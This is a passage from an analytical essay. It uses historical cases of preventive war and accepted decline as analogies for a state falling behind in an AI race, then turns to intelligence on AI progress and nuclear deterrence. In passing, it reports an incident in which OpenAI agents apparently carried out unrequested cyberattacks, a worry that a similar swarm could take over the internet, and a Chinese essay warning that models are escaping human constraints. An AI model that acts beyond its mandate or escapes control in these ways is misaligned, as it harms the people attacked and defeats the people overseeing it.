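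Stalin did not become more accommodating in the meantime. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the Americans hoped the Soviet Union would be more flexible at a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. But Stalin had decided on a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" because he feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. Holloway finds that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise. In 1948 he posed a serious challenge by blockading the western sectors of Berlin, but he stopped short of fighting.

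The atomic monopoly gave the United States a large but limited lead, so Stalin could risk refusing American demands. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and Moscow knew from the spy Klaus Fuchs that the stockpile was small. The Soviet army could meanwhile threaten to overrun Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Gentile (2000) explains in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that the officers expected the attacks to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but thought this might strengthen the population's will to fight.

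Stalin also had no useful way to attack. Soviet forces could invade Germany or France, but they could not reach the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made the material for American bombs. The Soviet Union could, however, copy the bomb. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet project, many of them prisoners. Moscow tested a bomb in August 1949, twenty months behind its own target but several years before the CIA thought probable. Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have succeeded by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. Stalin's disadvantage was therefore temporary, and waiting was much safer than fighting.

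Holloway doubts that Stalin would have changed course even if Truman had given up all thought of using the bomb for political pressure. The American monopoly itself worried Stalin, so he would still have wanted a bomb of his own. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan in talks on international control of atomic energy, but the talks failed. Stalin's toughness also hurt him by helping to convince Western governments that they needed to rearm and form NATO. A state that is behind in AI could likewise avoid war and still frighten its rival into moving faster.

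### The United States loses its monopoly

American leaders could see that their lead would not last, and some wanted to use it first. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat. In 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests in the Pacific concluded that only offensive measures could generally protect the country, and that the country must be ready to take them before an enemy could do serious damage. Gentile describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, forwarded this advice to President Truman for consideration. Truman did not act on it.

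In those years the United States could hardly have carried out such an attack. In April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that no bombs were ready for immediate use. During the Berlin crisis a year later, senior officials recommended a war plan that called for at least 100 bombs, when the country had about 50 and only 32 aircraft to deliver them. Silverstone (2003) concludes in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* that moral objections were never really tested in this period, but he notes that Truman made no urgent effort to build the forces a preventive war would have needed.

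The year 1950 was a better test. The Soviet Union had tested its bomb, the Korean War had begun, and the American stockpile had grown to nearly 300. The case for attacking, as TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set it out, was that American superiority would never be greater and that the Soviets might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centres of American industry. Truman's officials accepted much of this. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategy paper they wrote that April, described the American position as declining and listed war as one of four possible courses. They expected the Soviet Union to be able to deliver about 100 bombs to American targets by mid-1954.

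The National Security Council paper rejected preventive war all the same. Silverstone quotes its reasoning that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". The paper also argued that even a very serious first blow would offer only the prospect of gaining the upper hand in a long war. It saw an alternative in rapid rearmament, because the United States and its allies had far greater economic and military potential than the Soviet bloc. Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators". When General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter that summer that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week, the air force removed him from his post.

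President Eisenhower had fewer objections of principle. In "A 'Wasting Asset'", the historian Marc Trachtenberg collected evidence that preventive war tempted top American officials into the mid-1950s. In June 1954 Eisenhower asked his National Security Council whether the country should get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and added that he had raised the question before and had always meant it seriously. By the end of that year he had approved a policy that ruled out preventive war. Silverstone gives three reasons: Soviet retaliation would kill millions of Americans, Eisenhower could not imagine what to do with the world after such a victory, and he could not ask Congress to debate a surprise attack in secret.

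Most Americans also opposed a preventive war. In August 1954, 76% opposed attacking the Soviet Union while the United States still had the advantage in nuclear weapons, even though 64% said that October that they expected a major war with the Soviets sooner or later. *Preventive War and American Democracy* (Silverstone 2007) treats this reluctance as a norm that restrained American leaders for decades. It probably did restrain Truman, but he never had to choose between his principles and an easy victory, because the United States had too few bombs in the 1940s and by 1954 the Soviets could hit back. Americans were also losing only their invulnerability. They still had the larger economy and expected to remain free, so they were giving up much less than a state that fell under a rival's control.

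### China's bomb, 1960–64

By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. President John F. Kennedy was interested in a strike on the Chinese nuclear programme, which would have resembled Israel's later raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor more than a world war. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, report that he mused that an unmarked aircraft might destroy the few Chinese facilities. An adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the decade.

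In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy tried to interest the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in cooperating against China's nuclear weapons programme, but Khrushchev refused. American officials then studied other options, including sabotage teams from Taiwan. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking into using nuclear weapons instead.

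Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most to change the argument. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. He expected Beijing to use its weapons mainly to deter an attack on its own territory. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his finding that "present policies require no change".

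In April 1964 he turned to the strike itself and recorded four main objections:

- American intelligence might not have found all the important sites.
- An attack would buy perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground and with better air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.
- An unprovoked attack would do the United States great political harm abroad.

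Johnson also listed benefits, chiefly that India and perhaps Japan would have less reason to build bombs. George Rathjens, an arms control official, thought Johnson had given these too little weight. Rathjens added that the destruction of two or three great cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

The first objection was stronger than Johnson knew. American analysts assumed China would make its bomb from plutonium, and they watched a suspected reactor at Baotou. They thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, but it had been producing bomb-grade material since January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have left that plant untouched. An attacker could make a similar mistake with AI by bombing a rival's largest data centre while the decisive work went on elsewhere.

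On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers decided that letting China test a nuclear bomb was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he agreed. They would consider attacking China's nuclear sites only if the United States and China were already fighting. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador dismissed another American approach and said that Chinese nuclear weapons would not matter to either superpower. China tested its bomb on 16 October. Johnson was running as the candidate of peace in an election only weeks away, and Burr and Richelson cannot tell how much this influenced him.

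They judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since China did not become more aggressive towards its neighbours in the way Kennedy had feared. Restraint did have some bad effects, as India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The case is encouraging because careful analysis calmed a government that had been close to panic. But the analysis was reassuring only because the United States would still be far stronger than China after China had the bomb. A careful study of a rival's approaching superintelligence might support the opposite conclusion.

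### The Soviet retreat, 1985–91

Few great powers have given up as much without losing a war as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev. When he took power in March 1985, Soviet economic growth had been slowing for more than a decade, and the armed forces were consuming around 15% of the country's output, or more by some estimates. He signed a treaty with the United States to scrap a class of missiles in 1987, announced a cut of 500,000 troops in 1988 and withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan in 1989. Later that year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and in 1990 he agreed that a united Germany could belong to NATO.

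Scholars disagree about why the Soviet Union accepted its loss of power. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), by Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, argues that economic decline left Moscow with little choice. Western companies were spreading research and production across many countries, and the Soviet Union fell further behind because it was shut out of these networks. Even officials who disliked Gorbachev's reforms, they note, agreed that the country had to reduce its military burden. Robert English replies that decline did not determine how Moscow would respond, and that another leader might have muddled through for years or become more hostile. He argues that Gorbachev drew on ideas that reform-minded Soviet intellectuals had been developing since the 1950s, including the belief that the West was not an enemy and that neither side could be safe unless the other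 was.

Economic weakness made some kind of retreat likely, and any Soviet leader would have wanted cheaper defence. It explains less well why Gorbachev refused to use force in 1989, when the Soviet army could still have crushed the protests in East Germany as it had crushed an uprising there in 1953. His own beliefs seem to have mattered most in that decision.

Nuclear weapons made it less risky to act on those beliefs. The Soviet Union had roughly 40,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, so it no longer needed Poland and East Germany as a barrier against invasion. Its scientists also thought they could counter American missile defences cheaply. Western governments tried to make the retreat easier too. President George H. W. Bush avoided gloating when the Berlin Wall fell. West Germany paid billions of marks towards housing the returning Soviet troops and accepted a limit of 370,000 on united Germany's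 armed forces.

Some of the assurances did not last. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" to the east. No treaty included the promise, and historians still argue about whether it covered anything beyond East Germany. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Gorbachev may have needed to believe in Western goodwill to retreat as far as he did, and his experience might make the next declining state less willing to trust similar assurances.

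Gorbachev also did not know how much power he was giving up, because he hoped that reform would revive Soviet socialism and expected to keep the union together. By the time this looked doubtful, reversing course would have required great bloodshed and lost him the Western loans he needed. Hardliners tried to overthrow him in August 1991, on the eve of a treaty that would have handed power to the Soviet republics, but they failed within three days. The Soviet Union ceased to exist that December. Gorbachev lost his office but lived freely until 2022, whereas Romania's communist ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had been shot by a firing squad in 1989. China's leaders know how the Soviet reforms ended and would be much less likely to give up power by accident in a similar way.

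### How often declining powers retreat

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent identified 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of great powers by economic size and stayed down for at least five years. The declining state retrenched, or reduced its commitments, in between 11 and 15 of these cases, depending on how one classifies the doubtful ones. States retrenched by, for instance, cutting military spending, avoiding disputes or relying more on allies. Those that declined faster generally retrenched more. The state later regained its old rank in six of the 15 cases with retrenchment and in none of the three without it.

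Between 61% and 83% of the declining powers in the study retrenched, which is evidence against the idea that such powers usually lash out. The figures are weaker evidence about preventive war than they appear, however. A state can retrench in one region to prepare for war in another, as Britain did when it left the Americas to the United States and brought its fleet home to face Germany. The study also measures decline by rank in economic output, which doesn't capture the fears about railways and army reforms that drove Germany in 1914. And a state that attacks because it expects to be weaker in ten years may do so before its rank falls.

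The finding about recovery is also hard to interpret. Retrenchment may not have caused the recovery, because states with milder or temporary troubles may have found it easier both to retrench and to recover. Kyle Haynes argues that a declining power is more likely to withdraw from a region if a capable and friendly state can take over there. Britain could leave the Caribbean to the United States under those conditions. A state losing to its main adversary in AI would have no such state to take over from it.

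### What separates the two groups

The table compares these cases with the attacks on Russia and France in 1914, on the United States in 1941, and on the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran. The entries are rough judgements of how the governments saw their situation at the time. "Danger to the rulers" means the danger they would have faced if they had not fought.

| Case | Speed of the shift | Cost of war | Chance that attack would work | Expected treatment by the winner | Time to recover | Danger to the rulers |
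|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked: Germany, 1914 | About three years | Very high | Fair but falling | Russian domination | No recovery expected | Limited |
| Attacked: Japan, 1941 | One to two years | Very high | Low | Loss of empire, dependence | No recovery expected | High, from their own officers |
| Attacked: Israel against Iraq, 1981 | A few years | Low | Good, for a delay | Possible destruction | None once Iraq had a bomb | Low |
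| Attacked: Israel and the US against Iran, 2025–26 | Disputed | Moderate | Good, for a delay | Possible destruction, for Israel | None once Iran had a bomb | Low |
| Accepted: Britain, around 1900 | Decades | High | Very low | Tolerable | No recovery expected | Low |
| Accepted: Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Almost overnight | Very high | Almost none | Political pressure | A few years | Low |
| Accepted: US against the Soviet Union, 1945–54 | About five to ten years | High, later catastrophic | Uncertain | Hostile | Good prospects, through rearmament | Low |
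| Accepted: US against China, 1960–64 | Slow | Moderate, with a risk of wider war | Fair, for a delay | Little change | Not needed, as the US stayed ahead | Low |
| Accepted: Soviet Union, 1985–91 | Slow, then sudden | Catastrophic | None | Tolerable, with aid | Hoped for, through reform | High but underestimated |

The speed of the shift alone does not distinguish the states that accepted a loss of power from those that attacked. Stalin faced the most sudden shift of all and did not attack. Danger to the rulers explains little more, although it probably mattered in Japan. Officers there had murdered several senior politicians in the 1930s, and ministers who gave way to the Americans had reason to fear the same.

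The chance that an attack would succeed is a better guide to whether states accepted a loss of power, since most of those that did had no promising way to attack. But Japan fought despite poor odds, and in 1964 the United States declined to strike China, although it could have hoped to delay China's nuclear program by about as much as Israel later sought to delay Iraq's.

The great-power cases best fit a pattern in which states escalated when they both saw no way to recover and expected to suffer badly under their rivals, as Germany and Japan did. Each state that accepted its loss thought it could recover, live with the result, or both. Britain had no hope of overtaking the United States again but did not much fear it. Stalin feared the Americans but expected to have a bomb within a few years. The strikes on Iraq and Iran fit this pattern less well, because the attackers already had far stronger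 forces than their targets and attacked largely because they could do so without risking their own destruction. A trailing state that thought an AI lead would be permanent, and that could easily sabotage it, would feel the dread that Germany and Japan felt while facing the low risks of these later strikes.

Nine cases are too few to establish any of this. If coin tosses decided every yes and no in the table, a given column would still separate the states that attacked from those that accepted the loss, with at most one mistake, about 4% of the time. With six columns, the chance that at least one would do so is roughly one in five. Combining two columns after seeing the results, as in the last paragraph, makes a false pattern even easier to find. Hindsight may also have biased the entries, because a loss is easier to call tolerable when we know the state accepted it.

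The cases are also limited as evidence because none of these states accepted a future in which it could no longer defend itself, and adding more cases might not fix this. They accepted a smaller empire, a stronger rival or a new vulnerability, but Britain kept its navy, Stalin kept an army that could march to the Atlantic, and the Americans and Gorbachev kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy any attacker.

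## Would the trailing state see the shift in time, and believe it?

German generals before 1914 could count Russia's battalions and railways, and Japanese planners in 1941 could count the warships the United States was building. A government falling behind in AI would have much less to count, so it might miss a real shift in power until it could no longer respond, or attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened.

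### What a rival can hide

Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but not the data, code and training methods that a model's abilities depend on. A company can also copy a finished model and run it in a building it already uses for something else.

Foreign governments mostly see the models that companies choose to release. An American lab whose model could do most of the lab's research would have commercial reasons to use it internally without announcing it, and analysts in Beijing might then judge the American lead from products that were months out of date. American analysts have a somewhat easier task for now, because the strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight.

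Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are a poor measure of military value. A high score in mathematics is weak evidence that a model could find a submarine or blind an air-defence network. Rendall and colleagues call existing assessments of AI imprecise and often off target, and expect rivals to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. They add that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its networks. Both sides might then expect to win.

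Governments also do not agree on what would count as the moment of danger. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the order gave regulators 60 days to define the new term.

A frightened government might set a threshold anyway. In the early 1980s the KGB ran a computer model that scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. An American intelligence review completed in 1990 reports that the Soviets considered a score below 40 dangerously low, and that by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. They did not attack, but a drop of a few more points in a very rough index might have seriously alarmed Moscow.

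### What a rival can see

Computing power is the easiest part of an AI programme to observe because large data centres are hard to hide, but estimates of it still vary widely. Segal's figures for May 2025 imply that the United States has five times as much as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, but notes that sources define a data centre differently.

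Computing power is also a loose guide to what a country's models can do. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes a substantial lead for democracies in computing power but says Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, partly explained this in written testimony to a US House committee. Chinese laboratories have fewer chips and much less capital, so they have turned to better algorithms and engineering to keep pace. Anyone who judged them by the size of their data centres would underestimate them and could miss a breakthrough that needed no new construction.

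Companies and independent evaluators publish a lot about what AI models can do. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They stood at about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models at seven months. At METR's rate, a model that far behind would have a time horizon of about seven hours when the leader's was 27. Nobody knows how to convert that gap into military power, since the tasks are mostly software.

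OpenAI released a different kind of evidence the same month. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it gets any further training. METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A foreign intelligence agency would normally have to steal information like this. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test, and the company could stop publishing at any time.

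A sudden stop in scientific publishing can be a clue to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The same clue would be weaker for AI, because a company that stops publishing may only be protecting a product.

### Missed shifts and false alarms

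A trailing state that misses a real shift accepts it by default, because its leaders find out how weak they are only when resistance has become hopeless. A state can also see a shift that isn't happening and attack needlessly. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had responded to the false alarm by building more missiles of its own, which was expensive but much safer than attacking.

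Without better intelligence, a government can reduce the chance of one of these mistakes only by increasing the chance of the other. Better intelligence has complicated effects too. In the earlier example of an effective preventive war with few losses, attacking was the better choice if the state thought the danger was more than 37.5% likely to be real. Suppose that the danger is real in ten of 100 similar situations, and that the state considers attacking only if its intelligence agencies raise an alarm. The numbers below are invented.

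| Quality of intelligence | Alarm if danger is real | Alarm if it is not | Belief after an alarm | Attacks per 100 | Needless attacks | Real shifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80% | 20% | 31% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Fair | 80% | 10% | 47% | 17 | 9 | 2 |
| Excellent | 95% | 1% | 91% | About 10 | About 1 | Fewer than 1 |

With poor intelligence, the state rightly distrusts its alarms and never attacks. With fair intelligence, it trusts them enough to attack 17 times, and more than half of the attacks are needless. Excellent intelligence prevents nearly all the needless attacks but not those that respond to a real danger. Improving intelligence could therefore raise the risk of war at first and lower it later. However, the example assumes that a war would do the state little harm. A state that feared nuclear retaliation would need to be much more certain before it attacked, and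 it could also respond to an alarm by racing harder or building up other forces.

Leaders may also reject a correct warning, as Beria did with accurate reports about the American bomb until Hiroshima. A peacetime lead in AI might never produce such clear proof.

### Gradual change or a sudden gap

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts that any state will gain an absolute advantage all at once. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields well before others. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making involve too many interacting causes for even a very intelligent system to get results quickly. If he is right, the trailing state will see no obvious threshold at which to attack.

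ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* describes research finding that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than eye-catching weapons. But it says AI could be different if it speeds up its own development.

That exception is the main argument on the other side. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. It finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says that people understand much less about how far this would accelerate AI's capabilities.

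The 2026 measurements count against Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will take longer than its advocates suggest. They weaken his argument about unevenness and delay much less, because a sudden advance in software does not build factories or train crews. The two sides are partly describing different things, since a gap could open in a laboratory within months and take years to appear in most armed forces.

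Cyber operations are the exception. Amodei's essay discusses a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Mazarr expects gradual change to calm governments, and it probably would, but it would not make the trailing state safe. A state that falls slightly further behind every few months may never reach a point that seems to justify drastic action, and could lose its ability to resist without having made a decision. Mazarr also accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, so a government that wrongly expects a sudden gap could still attack to prevent it.

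### Is the period of uncertainty the most dangerous?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether speed makes the race more dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI, when states cannot judge one another's abilities, intentions or limits. They assume the worst and build up their own strength, which frightens other states into doing more. She compares this period to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba under deep uncertainty. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because a longer wait for AGI gives states more chances to miscalculate.

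Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce uncertainty. Governments could use it to predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and might adopt common simulation methods without sharing their secrets. Her case depends on the assumptions that governments and companies can see enough, such as test results and the scale of training, to follow one another's progress, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away.

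Uncertainty can cause needless wars, as Kreps argues, and Debs and Monteiro reach a similar conclusion about hidden weapons programmes. But better information calms a government only if the truth is tolerable. Stalin knew from his spies that the Americans had few atomic bombs, which helped him to wait. Japan's planners in 1941 forecast the naval balance fairly accurately and decided to attack soon because of it.

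Her own example of Cuba is also awkward for her argument, because clearer information about the balance of power helped to create the crisis. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones, which ended most of the uncertainty about the missile gap. Many historians think that Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to make up for this exposed weakness. The crisis still involved serious misjudgements, since Khrushchev did not expect Kennedy's reaction.

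Shared forecasting would face a similar problem. While only one state had AGI, the other would have to trust its rival's predictions or do without them. The trailing state might also learn from an accurate prediction that it would soon be at its rival's mercy.

Kreps's timetable already looks too slow. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He considers speed a danger in itself, because competitors cut corners on safety and security to stay ahead. If he is roughly right about the date, the ambiguous period will be short. Kreps should welcome that, but governments will have little time to create the openness her argument depends on. She acknowledges that openness is hard to achieve, because a state that reveals its progress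 while its rival hides could lose out, and that China might prefer secrecy.

The most dangerous time may come slightly later than she suggests, when the uncertainty begins to decrease. Deep uncertainty gives a cautious government a reason to wait, but a government that has just become convinced of the danger and thinks it still has a few months to act has more reason to attack.

### What Chinese sources suggest

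China's armed forces have reacted strongly to one demonstration of AI. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that Chinese strategists have long associated with warfare. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a CNAS report, says the Chinese military held seminars on what the match meant. Some of its thinkers took the result as evidence that AI could plan and command better than people, and predicted that combat would eventually become too fast for people to follow. In his report to the party congress in October 2017, Xi Jinping called for faster development of military AI.

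AlphaGo had no direct military use, so a public demonstration may change officials' beliefs more than its practical importance justifies. China responded by investing, at a time when it thought it could catch up. Military theorists also have reasons to exaggerate a new technology's importance, and their articles are not war plans.

The most authoritative recent text is an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published on 16 November 2026 under the name Qing Yuan. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. It also says that traditional assessments struggle to predict the limits of advanced AI agents. *Qiushi*'s website ran the warning again on 27 November.

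The essay expresses fear of AI itself, not of a rival that controls it. Qing Yuan complains that "certain countries" impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, and that trust between major powers keeps falling, but never mentions that one of them might gain a decisive lead. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also notes that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

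Other Chinese writing fits the outlook of a fast follower, which expects to stay close behind and profit from applying the technology widely. In a September 2026 essay, Zhou Li writes that the gap with the United States at the frontier is still narrowing. The scholar Jiang Yuhao, as summarised by ChinaTechNews, stresses that AI has done little to raise productivity outside the technology industry. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching and consider applying AI at least as important as having the best model.

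Some Chinese companies seem to expect more dramatic progress. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the post by jacquesthibs, whose impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

None of this is strong evidence of what Beijing would do in a crisis. Officials who feared permanent inferiority would have good reason not to say so publicly, and a government preparing sabotage would certainly hide it. Actions that involve sacrifice are better evidence. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and releasing strong models for anyone to download would be an odd choice for a state that expected a fight over them. For now, China seems more likely to miss a real shift than to attack over an imaginary one, though a demonstration as striking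 as AlphaGo could change that quickly.

### What American leaders say

President Trump was responding to calls for tighter regulation when he told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He blamed those calls on "negative forces" raising things that would not happen. Taken literally, his remark would make an American defeat intolerable, but it may be better evidence of domestic politics than of how the United States would respond to losing.

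His government has not consistently acted on it. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the loser would fall under the winner's power would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to the post by jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

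Amodei holds no public office, but he runs one of the leading laboratories and has set out his views in much more detail. In a September essay, he argues for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. According to Bauschard, Amodei would let companies in democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. Amodei thinks that if China led in AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also supported export controls and praised a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents.

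Amodei's words are weak evidence of what the American government intends. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Amodei has a financial interest in how governments regulate his rivals. Officials in Beijing may not discount his words for this reason. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted twelve mentions of China in the September essay and quoted a Chinese technology commentator who called its rhetoric hostile. It also quoted Amodei's hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

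Bauschard warns that such a lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which suggested that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Patell and Guest consider three beliefs necessary for a trailing state to fear for its existence. A Chinese official who took Amodei at face value would find support for two of them: that an AI lead can bring military dominance, and that the United States is moving quickly towards such a lead. Amodei does not call for subjugating China, but an official who already distrusted Washington might still believe that this was its aim.

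## Would nuclear weapons make the disadvantage tolerable?

A Chinese official who feared subjugation would still know that China, which had roughly 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, can destroy American cities. If enough warheads could always reach their targets, an invasion would be too dangerous for Washington to attempt even if Beijing fell far behind in AI. The answer therefore depends largely on whether AI could take that protection away, and on what Beijing would do if it expected this to happen.

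### How a weak state holds off a strong one

A state has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces could still retaliate after an enemy's best first strike. Survival matters more than numbers, because a thousand warheads at a few known bases might tempt an attacker in a way that a dozen on a submarine nobody can find would not. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

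James Fearon explains the effect in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could threaten to destroy the enemy's cities, so the ability to resist depended on having a large army and an economy to support it. A nuclear state can destroy cities without winning a battle. North Korea has 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, yet neither America nor China could safely overthrow its government by force.

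Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the example of North Korea in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but can seldom make it do anything it strongly opposes. Even if AI multiplied their output by ten, raising the ratio to ten thousand to one, it is hard to see why North Korea would give in.

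Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him, so he can outbid a much stronger opponent. In the formula for preventive war, a secure deterrent raises both the harm a state can expect from attacking a nuclear rival and the share that the trailing state can expect to keep if it holds back.

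Nuclear weapons best protect a state's own territory. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody would have believed a threat to start a nuclear war over it. They conclude that a United States that lost the AI race would lose its power to police the world but could still defend itself. By the same logic, if China fell behind in AI, it could probably keep the mainland safe but might have to give up on taking Taiwan.

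Nuclear weapons would also do little to protect rulers who mainly fear subversion. A threat to destroy Los Angeles over leaked documents or an online influence campaign would not be believable, especially if nobody could prove who was responsible. Fearon himself expects AGI's worst effects on security to come from terrorism and subversion.

### Why a disarmed rival is so hard to achieve

To remove a rival's deterrent, a state would need to destroy practically every warhead before launch or stop practically every one afterwards. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

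A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would all have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the attack against the real target. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 targets and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one target survives. Raising the attacker's chance to 99.9% per target still leaves about a 10% chance that at least one survives. In reality the chances would be linked. One stolen database might reveal every launcher, or one software error might spare them all, and the attacker would have trouble finding out in advance which would happen.

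A near-perfect defence looks harder still. It would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at twenty times the speed of sound and destroy them within half an hour. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over twenty years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

The trailing state would also respond, and many of its options are cheap and need no advanced AI. The table draws on responses described by Fearon and by Winter-Levy and Lalwani.

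| What the leading state might learn to do | How the trailing state could respond |
|---|---|
| Track submarines | Build quieter boats, jam sensors, play recorded submarine noise underwater, patrol in guarded waters or even large lakes |
| Track mobile launchers | Hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, move at night, disable satellites in a crisis |
| Block or fake launch orders | Cut networks off from the outside, use printed code tables, give commanders sealed orders |
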